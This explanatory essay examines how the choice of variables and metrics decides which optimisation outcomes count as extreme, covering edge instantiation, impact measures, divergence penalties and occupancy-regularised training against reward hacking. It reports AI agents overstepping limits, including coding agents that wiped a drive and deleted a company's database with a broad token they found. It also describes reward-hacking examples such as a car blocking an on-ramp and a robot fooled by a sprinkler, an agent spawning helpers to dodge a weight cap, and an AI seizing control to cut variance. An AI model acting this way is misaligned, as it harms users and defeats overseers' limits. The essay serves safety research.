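# How the choice of representation decides which outcomes count as extreme

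## What makes an outcome extreme, and what a representation is

Many artificial intelligence systems work by optimisation. A designer gives the system a way to score possible results, and the system searches for the action whose result scores highest. AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent such systems from doing harm, have long suspected that a hard enough search tends to end at high-scoring solutions that nobody had in mind. Many of their proposals therefore penalise solutions that are extreme or far from what a trusted operator would do.

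Any such penalty works on a representation, which is a way of describing actions or outcomes. Someone has to choose the variables, their units and how finely to divide them. Two engineers who use different representations can disagree about whether the same event was extreme without either making a mistake.

### Edge instantiation

Eliezer Yudkowsky hypothesizes in *Edge instantiation*, a wiki article he last edited in 2016, that for most scoring functions people might write down or teach to an advanced AI, the best-scoring solution lies at an edge of the space of solutions. To a person, that solution would look like a very odd instance of what they asked for, or like no instance at all.

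One of Yudkowsky's examples concerns a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard for machines that would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and whose basic motivation would be human happiness. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough machine of this kind would fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces, because a given amount of matter yields the most smiles when each is as small as possible. Hibbard objected that a superintelligent machine would recognise faces better than people do and would hardly mistake tiny pictures for smiles. Yudkowsky answered in his essay *Magical Categories* that accuracy on familiar cases does not guarantee that the machine will classify new ones as people would. A training set of smiles, frowns, cats and boats contains no molecular faces, so it fits a concept of "smile" that includes them just as well as one that excludes them.

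The other example borrows the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. An artificial agent tasked with adding water to a cauldron floods the workplace because its score rises with the amount of water. If the designer forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it can build other agents without exceeding the limit, and they do the flooding. If the score is instead 1 whenever the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, more water earns nothing. But refilling the cauldron repeatedly still raises the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, so an agent that maximises its expected score will keep refilling it. Yudkowsky concluded that the problem is hard to fix with simple patches, because when one edge is blocked, the new maximum is likely to lie at another.

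### Unconstrained variables

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the point more generally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a reply to Jaron Lanier's talk *The Myth Of AI* (2014). When a system optimises an objective that depends on only k of its n variables, Russell wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He added that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables.

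*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this. In its model, a fixed list of attributes describes the world, and people want more of each. Every attribute has a floor, and resources are limited, so more of one attribute leaves less room for the others. A robot optimises an objective that includes only some of the attributes. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute. That would improve its score, so the process would not have converged. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss to people can be arbitrarily large, provided the floors are low enough.

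The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Four attributes matter: advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers score only A + B. If we set the minimum for each attribute at zero, A + B is highest when A and B each reach 7.07 and C and D fall to 0. True value is then 14.1, compared with 20 when each attribute is 5.

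The recommender's loss of value is real in any description, but "extreme value" and "unconstrained variable" refer to a particular list of variables. The same system can be described by A + C, A − C, B + D and B − D without losing information, because the original four numbers can be recovered from the new ones. At the optimum, each new variable equals 7.07. The sums can range from 0 to 14.1 and the differences from −10 to 10, so none of the variables is at an extreme value. None is unconstrained either, because the score A + B is half the sum of all four. The state is still on the edge of the feasible region, but it no longer fits the pattern Russell described, in which the objective leaves out some variables and those variables go to their limits.

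Russell wrote that unconstrained variables "often" go to extremes, and any list of variables will include exceptions. The essay *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that they are likely to do so only if the environment is perfectly known, which it never is. This is a fair objection to the theorem, whose robot operates in a world without chance events. It is a weaker objection to the cauldron example, where uncertainty makes the extra buckets worth fetching.

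*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* works out a similar case for a widget factory. An AI whose target is an ordinary level of production seems to have no reason to do anything drastic. Suppose, though, that its penalty is the squared gap between production and target. The expected penalty then has two parts:

expected penalty = (average production − target)² + variance of production

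Running the factory normally is enough to shrink the first part. The second part shrinks only as the AI removes sources of chance, for example by taking control of its supply chain or of people who might interrupt it. Average production stays at a usual value while its variance becomes highly unusual. An inspector whose only variable was average production would see nothing odd.

### A reservoir, and the basic terms

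In this invented example, a program controls the gate of a reservoir. Each morning it sets the gate anywhere from 0% (shut) to 100% open. The setting affects the river level downstream, the energy the turbines produce, and the populations of a rare fish and of algae. The river has 100 of the fish, and a standard water sample contains 1,000,000 algal cells. Energy output peaks at 60% open because beyond that point water spills past the turbines.

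The program is an agent in the sense Russell uses in a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: an entity that perceives and acts, which can be as simple as a thermostat. Its action space is the set of things it can do, as its designer has encoded them. Here that is the numbers from 0 to 100, though another designer might have allowed only "open" and "shut", or might have encoded the change since yesterday. Its outcome space is the set of results those actions can lead to, as described by a set of features. A feature is one measured property of an outcome, such as the river level or the number of fish. If the river floods a footpath and no feature records footpaths, the outcome space does not represent the flooding of the footpath. Russell gives a reason to expect similar gaps in objectives. He argues that outside the laboratory, people can seldom specify what they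 want completely and correctly.

A metric is a rule that gives a distance between any two actions or any two outcomes. For the gate, we can subtract one setting from the other, so 40% and 60% are twenty points apart. Outcomes have no such obvious metric, because someone has to decide how many fish are worth a centimetre of river level. A baseline is the state or course of events with which we compare an outcome, such as the river as it was yesterday or as it would have been if nobody had touched the gate.

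A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a paper on agents that exploit flaws in their scoring, uses the standard formal version, in which a policy assigns a probability to every available action in each state. One policy for the reservoir would open the gate to 80% with probability 0.9 when heavy rain is forecast, and otherwise leave it at 50%.

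A gate setting can be extreme in one representation and not in another. A gate 60% open is well inside the action space but gives the highest value of the energy feature. A gate 100% open is at the end of the action space but produces a moderate amount of energy.

### Four senses of "extreme"

In this literature, "extreme" refers to at least four properties, each of which depends on something besides the outcome itself.

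| Sense of "extreme" | What someone must supply | Reservoir example |
|---|---|---|
| On the boundary of what is feasible | A list of variables and the limits on them | The gate is 100% open |
| Far from a baseline | The baseline and a metric, including its units | The river stands two metres above yesterday's level |
| Improbable | A reference distribution, and a rule for which outcomes count as the same | The gate stands at a setting that operators chose on one day in a thousand |
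| A large change in value, or in what people can still achieve | A scale of value or a list of goals, and a point of comparison | The last fish dies, and nobody can restore the population |

A reference distribution is a probability distribution over actions or outcomes that defines what counts as ordinary. The operators' past gate settings would serve as one. If they open the gate fully for a few days every spring, then 100% is on the boundary but fairly common. A setting of 41.37% is far from either boundary but may never have occurred before. If we round settings to the nearest 10%, it becomes 40%, which is common.

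An outcome can be extreme because it is improbable, even where boundaries and distances are undefined. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a text generator has three possible outputs to a prompt, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward, which mixes acceptability with an irrelevant score, is 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Reward and acceptability correlate positively over the generator's ordinary behaviour, so the reward looks sound. But a maximiser picks the third output, which has the highest reward and is both the rarest and the least acceptable. The three outputs have no order or spacing, so the idea of an edge doesn't apply to them, and the third is extreme only in being improbable.

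An outcome's distance from the starting state doesn't determine its value either. If two fish out of 100 die, the count changes little. But if they were the only two females, the species has no future in that river, and people who hoped to keep it there no longer can. A large bloom of algae may change the cell count by hundreds of thousands and be gone by autumn. Impact measures, which penalize an agent for how much it changes the world, differ in which of these kinds of change they register. Yudkowsky points out that even a good penalty on large effects would not catch every case of edge instantiation, because some odd solutions have no large effect. For example, a single molecular smiley face in a laboratory dish would be a bizarre answer to a request for a smile, but it would leave the rest of the world mostly unchanged.

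An option with an extreme score can still be a good one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) models strong optimisation by ranking options by a proxy (a measurable stand-in for the true goal), keeping only the top fraction, and shrinking that fraction towards zero. The effect on the true goal depends on the tails of two distributions, the true goal's and the proxy error's. A heavier tail means that very large values become rare more slowly. If the true goal has the heavier tail, harder selection keeps helping. As the error's tail becomes the heavier one, harder selection first stops helping and can then make things worse. The top fraction depends on the distribution of options, so generating the options differently could change the result.

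### Comparing two distributions

To compare one policy with another, researchers often use a divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The relative entropy of P with respect to Q is the logarithm of how many times more likely each outcome is under P than under Q, averaged using the probabilities in P. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if any outcome has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q.

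Suppose the reservoir's human operators open the gate more than halfway on 10% of days, and the program does so on 50%. With the program as P and the operators as Q, the days above halfway contribute 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.805 and the other days contribute 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.294, so the divergence is 0.511. Swapping P and Q gives 0.368. A mathematical metric must give the same value in both directions, so KL divergence is not a metric, although people often call it one.

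Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models on a reward learned from people's judgements. It usually includes a KL divergence penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the model it started from. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for using the chi-squared divergence instead, which sums (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x) over the outcomes. For the reservoir, this divergence is 1.78. The wide-open days contribute 1.60 of that, because dividing by Q(x) gives heavy weight to whatever the operators rarely do.

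## How a small change in action becomes a large change in outcome

### One space in a command

The size of an action depends on how we write the action down. ShellCheck's *SC2114*, a help page for a tool that finds mistakes in scripts, gives an example from the Bumblebee NVIDIA driver, a piece of graphics software. One line of its code should have read

`rm -rf /usr/lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg`

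but the programmer had typed a space after `/usr`:

`rm -rf /usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg`

The command `rm -rf` deletes every folder listed after it without asking for confirmation, and a space separates one folder from the next. Without the extra space, the line removes one folder that belongs to the driver, but with it the line removes all of `/usr`, where a Linux system keeps most of its programs. If `/usr` holds 200,000 files and the driver's folder holds 5, the two commands differ by one character when compared as text, but by 199,995 files when compared by what they delete.

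In *Dangers of remove command* (2012), on an Ubuntu mailing list, a system administrator recalled making the same slip. He meant to empty the folder for temporary files with `rm -rf /tmp/*` but typed `rm -rf /tmp /*`, with an extra space, which deletes everything on the machine. He became suspicious only because the command was taking so long. By then, two essential system folders were gone and `/usr` was badly damaged. It was the only computer his whole branch used.

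A more destructive command can be the shorter one. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, on 27 November 2025 a user of Google's Antigravity, a programming tool whose AI agent can run commands, lost an entire drive when the agent tried to clear one project's temporary files. The agent had run `rmdir /s /q d:\`. The correct command would have been longer because it had to include the path from `d:\` to the project's folder, so a penalty on command length would have favoured the command that wiped the drive. According to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), the user had been running the tool in a mode that lets the agent execute commands without user input, and he accepted responsibility. He could not recover the deleted files, although he had copies of most of them on another drive.

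Counting steps doesn't give a fixed measure of an action's size either, because the count depends on which commands the action space contains. Suppose the reservoir's operators flush out silt each spring by holding the gate fully open for three days. If the action space contains a command called "spring flush", the program carries out the plan in one action. If it has a gate setting for every minute, the plan takes 4,320 actions. An engineer who typed "set gate 100" and pressed Enter every minute would need 56,160 keystrokes. A limit of 100 actions a day would allow the flush under the named command and prevent it under the minute-by-minute settings, even though the plan releases the same water in both cases.

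### Thresholds

Suppose heavy rain has raised the river below the dam. With the gate 42% open, the river stands at 3.98 metres, and each further percentage point raises it by 3 centimetres. The levee protecting the fields is 4 metres high. At 43%, the river reaches 4.01 metres, tops the levee and washes a gap in it. This floods 200 hectares of farmland, and each point beyond 43% floods another 5 hectares.

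Moving the gate from 42% to 43% raises the river by 3 centimetres, the same as any other one-point change. The jump occurs in how the area of flooded land depends on the river level, so an engineer who records only the level will not find it.

### Sensitive dynamics

A small difference can also grow over time. For example, two nearly identical states of the atmosphere can lead to quite different weather a few weeks later. If the gap between two courses of events doubles every day, it is 1,024 times its original size after ten days and more than a million times after twenty. It stops growing only when the two courses differ about as much as any two ordinary courses do. Such growth also makes it hard to work out what would have happened if an agent had done nothing, which is a problem for some impact measures.

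An action's effects can die away in one feature and grow in another. If the program releases slightly too much water, the extra water runs off to the sea and the river returns to its usual level. But if the release washes some algae into a warm side pool, their number may double every day until they run out of nutrients.

### Leverage through other people and machines

In Yudkowsky's cauldron example, the agent keeps to its 50-kilogram limit and still causes a flood, because the agents it builds can build more agents. If each one builds two more, the tenth generation has 1,024 members. If each of these carries 50 kilograms of water, together they bring about 51 tonnes.

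The limit applied to the weight that the original agent moved. The designer could instead limit the weight that anyone moves because of the agent. That would cover the flood, but the designer would then have to decide which movements the agent had caused, such as whether to count those of the plumber who comes to pump out the water.

An agent's small action can also have a large effect through machines that already exist. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

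In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database and that it had been trying to fix something unrelated. It found an access token on the customer's computer that gave it access to everything in the customer's account. The request consisted of little more than the token, the operation name `volumeDelete`, and the identifier of a storage volume. A token limited to one project, which Railway also offers, would have reduced what such a request could reach.

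The effect of the deletion also depended on where the instruction came from. If a person deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, so the person could change their mind. If a program requested the same deletion through Railway's programming interface, it took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface, so the same request now does much less damage, even though its wording hasn't changed.

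The size of the outcome depends on when we measure it. Live Science reported that the agent had deleted the backups along with the database. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway later recovered all the customer's data. So the company lost its database that day but had all its data back by the time Railway published its account.

### Lipschitz constants

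Mathematicians use a Lipschitz constant to describe how much a difference in action can grow on its way to the outcome. A number L is a Lipschitz constant if, for every pair of actions,

distance between their outcomes ≤ L × distance between the actions

People usually mean the smallest number for which this holds. For the gate after heavy rain, that number depends on which settings we include and how we measure the outcome. This table assumes the program can choose only whole-number settings.

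| Gate settings | L, with outcomes in centimetres of river level | L, with outcomes in hectares flooded |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 42% | 3 per point | 0 per point |
| 43% to 100% | 3 per point | 5 per point |
| 0% to 100% | 3 per point | 200 per point |

The 200 comes from a single pair of gate settings, 42% and 43%. Engineers who had tested the gate only up to 42% would estimate L for flooding at 0, and all their test results would be consistent with that estimate.

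If the program can choose any setting, no finite L exists for flooding. The river reaches the top of the levee at 42⅔%. Settings of 42.6% and 42.7% are a tenth of a point apart, and the flooded area differs by about 200 hectares, which is 2,000 hectares per point. For 42.66% and 42.67%, the ratio is about 20,000, and it keeps rising without limit as we choose settings closer to 42⅔% on either side.

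A cap on actions usefully limits outcomes only if we know L and it is small. With whole-number settings, a cap of one point guarantees that no more than 200 hectares will flood, but a one-point change is enough to cause that flood, so the cap gives no protection. To guarantee less than 10 hectares, the cap would have to be below 0.05 points, and the program could then never move the gate.

Whether L is "modest" depends on both metrics. If we describe the gate as a fraction from 0 to 1, L becomes 20,000 hectares per unit, but the one-point cap becomes 0.01 and the guarantee is still 200 hectares. Changing units makes no difference as long as we convert the cap too. Measuring outcomes by river level instead of hectares does make a difference, because the guarantee becomes 3 centimetres, which sounds harmless. We could also define the distance between two actions as the difference in the land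 they flood. Then L would be at most 1, but we could not calculate the distance without already knowing what each action does.

L is only an upper limit, so a large change in action may have almost no effect. When the reservoir has fallen below the bottom of the gate, moving the gate from 0% to 100% releases no water. A penalty of one unit per percentage point would be 100 for this move and 1 for a one-point move that floods the fields.

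Lipschitz constants can also describe growth over time. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) derives a bound for an agent that moves among others it doesn't control. Let s be the most by which a unit change in action can shift the next state, and g the factor by which a gap between two states can grow in one step. If no action changes by more than Δu, the agent's path over T steps moves by at most

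s × (1 + g + g² + … + g^(T−1)) × Δu

With s = 1, a unit change in action and 50 steps, the bound is just under 10 when g is 0.9 and 1,164 when g is 1.1. When g is 1, gaps neither grow nor shrink, and the bound is 50 because the agent repeats the change 50 times.

A similar bound applies to the other agents. They can react to both the agent's path and its actions, and their own changes in behaviour can then grow. Suppose that all gaps can grow by 10% per step, that each unit of change in the agent's path shifts the others' next state by up to 2, and that each unit of change in its action shifts it by up to 1. After ten steps, the agent's path will have shifted by at most 15.9, but the others' state could have shifted by as much as 524. These are worst cases, and the actual shifts could be far smaller.

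Some training methods build Lipschitz constants into their guarantees. *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2024) measures how far each action lies from the one a conservative policy would take, then uses Lipschitz constants to turn that distance into a bound on future safety. In *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022), Saleh, Ghaffari and colleagues assume that a Lipschitz constant links the distance between two policies to the distance between the states they lead to. Under this and further assumptions about stability, they prove that no update to a policy lowers its expected reward. The proof needs coefficients that depend on the system being controlled. The basic version of their method uses fixed values for these, and the advanced version tries several and keeps the one that performs best. Trying several values is reasonable for simulated robots, but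 finding the coefficient for flooding this way at a real reservoir would mean causing a flood.

### Metrics and divergences

Suppose the operators always choose 42% on days like this and the program always chooses 43%. The two settings are one percentage point apart, but the KL divergence of the program's policy from the operators' is infinite, because the program always does something they never do. It would also be infinite if the program always chose 100%. Stein, Datar and Ay (2026), in *Well-Posed KL-Regularized Control via Wasserstein and Kalman-Wasserstein KL Divergences*, trace this to the fact that KL divergence does not depend on how far apart the possible values are.

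They contrast it with the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the settings are. If we picture each probability distribution as a heap of earth, the Wasserstein distance is the average distance the earth must move to turn one heap into the other, using the plan that moves it least. For two policies that each always choose one setting, it is the gap between the settings. A program that always chooses 43% is 1 point from the operators, and one that always chooses 100% is 58 points away.

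*Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Distance Regularisation, with Applications to Multipolicy Learning* (2018) gives the example of three policies, each of which always follows its own single course of behaviour. Two of the courses are nearly alike and the third is very different. Every pair of policies is equally different under KL divergence, but the two similar policies are close together under the Wasserstein distance.

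The Wasserstein distance is computed from a metric that someone has to choose. In a grid-world example, *Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods* (2023) sets the distance between moving left and moving right at 1, and the distance between any other two moves at 4. Shifting half of the probability from left to right then gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.5, while shifting it from left to up gives 2. The KL divergence is the same for both shifts. When updates were limited to a size of 1 under each measure, the Wasserstein version found the best policy faster. This is weak evidence that one measure is better, because a limit of 1 under one isn't equivalent to a limit of 1 under the other. The result also concerns the speed of learning rather than safety.

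KL divergence becomes finite if both policies include some randomness. Saleh and colleagues note that for two bell curves of equal width σ, it equals the squared Wasserstein distance divided by 2σ². If the settings vary around 42% and 43%, the divergence is 0.005 when σ is 10 points, 0.5 when σ is 1 point, and 50 when σ is 0.1 points. So a designer can make the same one-point shift look small or large by choosing how much noise to add.

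Neither measure reflects the effect of the levee when we apply it to gate settings. Moving from always choosing 41% to always choosing 42% is harmless, and moving from 42% to 43% floods the fields, but in both cases the Wasserstein distance is 1 percentage point and the KL divergence is infinite. If we calculate the Wasserstein distance on flooded land instead, it is 0 hectares for the harmless change and 200 for the other. If we calculate it on river level, it is 3 centimetres for both.

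## Keeping an agent close to trusted behaviour, measured on actions or on states reached

A harmless one-point change in a gate setting looks the same as one that floods the fields when we measure only the settings. As a general remedy, Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing the states that two policies reach instead of the actions they choose. The trusted policy is called the base policy. It could be a model that imitates the reservoir's operators, or a language model before training on human feedback.

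### Rewards and time spent

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called the reward at each step, and training adjusts its policy to collect more reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and each step is a day, a reward counts 99% as much as the same reward a day earlier.

The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of discounted time it spends in each state, or in each state-action pair. Suppose the levee holds for 69 days, then breaks, and nobody repairs it. With γ at 0.99, the state "levee broken" has an occupancy of about 50%, because the first 69 days carry half the total weight.

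A policy's average reward is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's reward multiplied by its occupancy. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore get the same average reward, whatever the reward function is. This guarantee doesn't extend to two policies whose action probabilities are only close.

### A definition of reward hacking

The proxy reward is the one the agent trains on, and the true reward is what its designers want. Reward hacking is roughly when training raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this definition is too broad, because it also covers an agent trained on the negative of the true reward, even though nobody would call that reward a proxy.

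Whether a training reward counts as a proxy for the true reward depends on the base policy. The training reward is an r-correlated proxy if the two rewards have a correlation r above zero over state-action pairs sampled in proportion to the base policy's occupancy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

One of their examples is a simulated highway where a program drives a few of the cars. When people drive normally, higher average speeds are associated with shorter commutes, so average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes. A program trained to maximize average speed stops a car on the on-ramp permanently. Traffic on the highway speeds up, but the cars stuck on the ramp never arrive.

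The definition lets the two rewards disagree by any amount in states the base policy rarely or never reaches, which suits rewards learned from data. If a learned reward's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 5% of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 0.95, but this doesn't show how closely the rewards agree on behaviour outside the data. Whether a policy counts as hacking also depends on the base policy. A gate program that floods the fields twice a year is hacking if the operators flood them once, but not if they flood them three times and the two policies are otherwise alike.

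### The guarantee

Their Theorem 5.1 gives a lower limit on how much true reward a new policy gains over the base policy:

(gain in true reward) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ (gain in proxy reward) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

Each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy, so each gain is measured in units of that reward's ordinary variation. χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's occupancy measure from the base policy's. The theorem requires that the new policy reach only state-action pairs that the base policy also reaches, since otherwise χ² would be infinite.

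The proof isolates the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for. With both rewards scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the base policy, that part is the proxy minus r times the true reward, and its variance is 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the distribution can move a quantity's average by at most √(variance × χ²). This part can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) to the proxy's gain, and any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

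The largest improvement the bound can guarantee for a given departure from the base policy is smaller when the proxy is worse, even though the factor 1/r grows as r shrinks. A second result shows that the right-hand side can never exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. The factor multiplying √χ² is 0.05 when r is 0.1 and 0.63 when r is 0.9.

Rearranging the theorem gives a training objective, which is to maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²). A policy that scores higher on this than the base policy cannot be hacking, but such a policy may not exist. For every r strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both rewards but the bound cannot be used to certify any improvement. They also construct one where maximising the bound finds the best possible policy, so the method's usefulness in a given setting is an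 empirical question.

### From 1% to 2%

Their Theorem A.5 concerns penalties on action distributions instead. It covers KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and all other f-divergences, averaged over time with discounting, with any increasing function applied to the average. For each such penalty, there is an environment in which some policy scores higher than the base policy on proxy reward minus the penalty but gets less true reward.

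The environment in the proof has four states. An agent that starts in state 1, 2 or 4 stays there. In state 3, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to state 4. We can think of state 3 as an intact levee and state 4 as a broken one. The proxy counts only energy, which is higher once nobody has to protect the fields. Laidlaw and colleagues leave r and γ as symbols. The figures here come from setting r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 in their formulas.

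| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Time under base policy | Time under new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The rewards agree for 75% of the base policy's time and disagree for 25%, which gives the correlation of 0.5. The policies differ only in the chance of leaving state 3, which is 1% per step under the base policy and 2% under the new one. Over 100 steps, this difference raises the chance of having left from 63% to 87%. The average proxy reward rises from 0 to 0.083, and the average true reward falls from 0 to −0.083.

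In state 3, the KL divergence between the two action distributions is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.0039. In the other states it is zero. The new policy spends 8.3% of its time in state 3, so the average penalty is about 0.0003. A designer would need to multiply the penalty by more than 254 to cancel the gain in proxy reward.

The occupancy penalty is much larger. It can be calculated from states alone, because neither reward depends on the action. States 3 and 4 each contribute 0.0415²/0.125 to χ², for a total of 0.0276, whose square root is 0.166. Both standard deviations are 1, so λ is √0.75, or 0.866, and the penalty is 0.866 × 0.166, or 0.144. That exceeds the 0.083 gained, so the base policy scores higher. The theorem's lower limit on the change in true reward is −0.122, and the actual change is −0.083.

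Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call the original method's worst-case guarantee weak and derive a sharper one. They train the agent against the worst true reward that is still r-correlated with the proxy. With both rewards scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, their lower limit is

r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

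For the four-state example this equals −0.083, exactly the loss that occurs. In their experiments across five environments, the new method beats the original in worst-case return. This is unsurprising because the method optimises that quantity, but they also report higher average reward and less variation over a large range of correlations.

### Averages and sums

The small action penalty seems to conflict with the data-processing inequality, which *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives in a general form. The inequality implies that discarding information cannot raise the KL divergence between two distributions. Because states follow from actions and chance, this would seem to prevent the states from differing more than the actions do, yet here they differ more.

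They don't, once we count all the actions. Imagine that someone keeps a complete record of events up to a day picked at random, where each day's chance of being picked is proportional to its discounted weight. The KL divergence between the records under the two policies is exactly the discounted sum of the per-step divergences, because the probabilities that belong to the environment are the same under both and cancel. An occupancy measure keeps only the last state and action of each record. Discarding the rest cannot raise the divergence, so

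KL between occupancy measures ≤ discounted sum of per-step KL = averaged KL / (1 − γ)

*Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) proves the same bound by another route. In the four-state example, the sum is 0.0003/0.01, or about 0.033, and the KL divergence between the occupancy measures is 0.014, so the inequality holds comfortably. The penalty looked tiny because it was averaged over the whole horizon, while the damage accumulated over it. This reconciliation is derived from the published formulas, and Laidlaw and colleagues do not discuss it.

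Longer horizons widen the gap. In their construction, the base policy's chance of leaving state 3 is 1 − γ and the new policy's is twice that, which gives these values for r = 0.5:

| γ | Chance of leaving state 3 | Time in state 4 | Averaged KL | Summed KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% → 20% | 12.5% → 16.5% | 0.0038 | 0.038 |
| 0.99 | 1% → 2% | 12.5% → 16.7% | 0.00033 | 0.033 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% → 0.2% | 12.5% → 16.7% | 0.000032 | 0.032 |

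As γ approaches 1, the averaged penalty vanishes while the extra time in state 4 stays where it was. The sum hardly moves.

A designer could penalise the sum instead. With rewards between −1 and 1, Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in true reward to 0.26 in the example with γ = 0.99. Using the average by mistake would give a limit of 0.026, which the actual fall of 0.083 exceeds.

Penalizing the sum still allows slight hacking. Multiplied by 2.6, the sum would be a large enough penalty to rule out the policy that doubles the chance of leaving, at all three discounts. But with γ at 0.99, it would still allow a policy that raises the chance from 1% to 1.1%, which gains 0.012 in proxy reward for a penalty of 0.0015 and loses 0.012 in true reward. For small departures, KL and chi-squared divergences shrink with the square of the departure, while the gain shrinks only in proportion to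 it, so a small enough amount of hacking always gains more proxy reward than the penalty takes away. Theorem 5.1 avoids this by taking the square root of χ², which makes its penalty shrink in proportion to the departure too.

A penalty on actions also leaves out the divergence between the states reached. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives an identity in which the KL divergence between two state-action occupancy measures equals the divergence between the state occupancies plus the averaged divergence between the actions. In the example with γ = 0.99, the states account for 0.0141 of the total 0.0144, and the averaged action penalty covers only the remaining 0.0003.

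### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings, each with its own base policy:

- In the highway simulation, the true reward is the negative of average commute time and the proxy is average speed. The base policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
- In a model of the COVID-19 pandemic, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions. The base policy imitates a mix of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used.
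- In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the agent gives insulin. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, while the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin. The base policy imitates a conventional insulin controller.
- A small chatbot trains on the scores of a reward model built on a network of 70 million parameters. A reward model of 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward.
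- In a grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. When it stands in a certain sprinkler, all the tomatoes appear watered to it, and the proxy pays out accordingly. The base policy is one trained on the true reward, with a 10% chance of a random move.

Training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking in all five environments. The diabetes simulation shows most plainly why action penalties can fail to stop it. Laidlaw and colleagues plot a policy that differs from the base policy only in that it is somewhat more likely to give slightly less insulin. The two policies have nearly the same action distribution, but they lead to different blood glucose levels, and the patient's typical level under the new policy is far outside the healthy range.

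An occupancy penalty is harder to compute than an action penalty because no simple formula gives the occupancy of a neural network's policy. The researchers' method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), trains a second network to tell whether a state-action pair came from the new policy or the base policy. The network's output approximates the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' occupancies. ORPO subtracts a penalty based on this ratio from the proxy reward, updates the policy and repeats the process.

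The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with higher numbers better. Traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| χ² on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
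| χ² on state-action pairs | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| KL on state-action pairs | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

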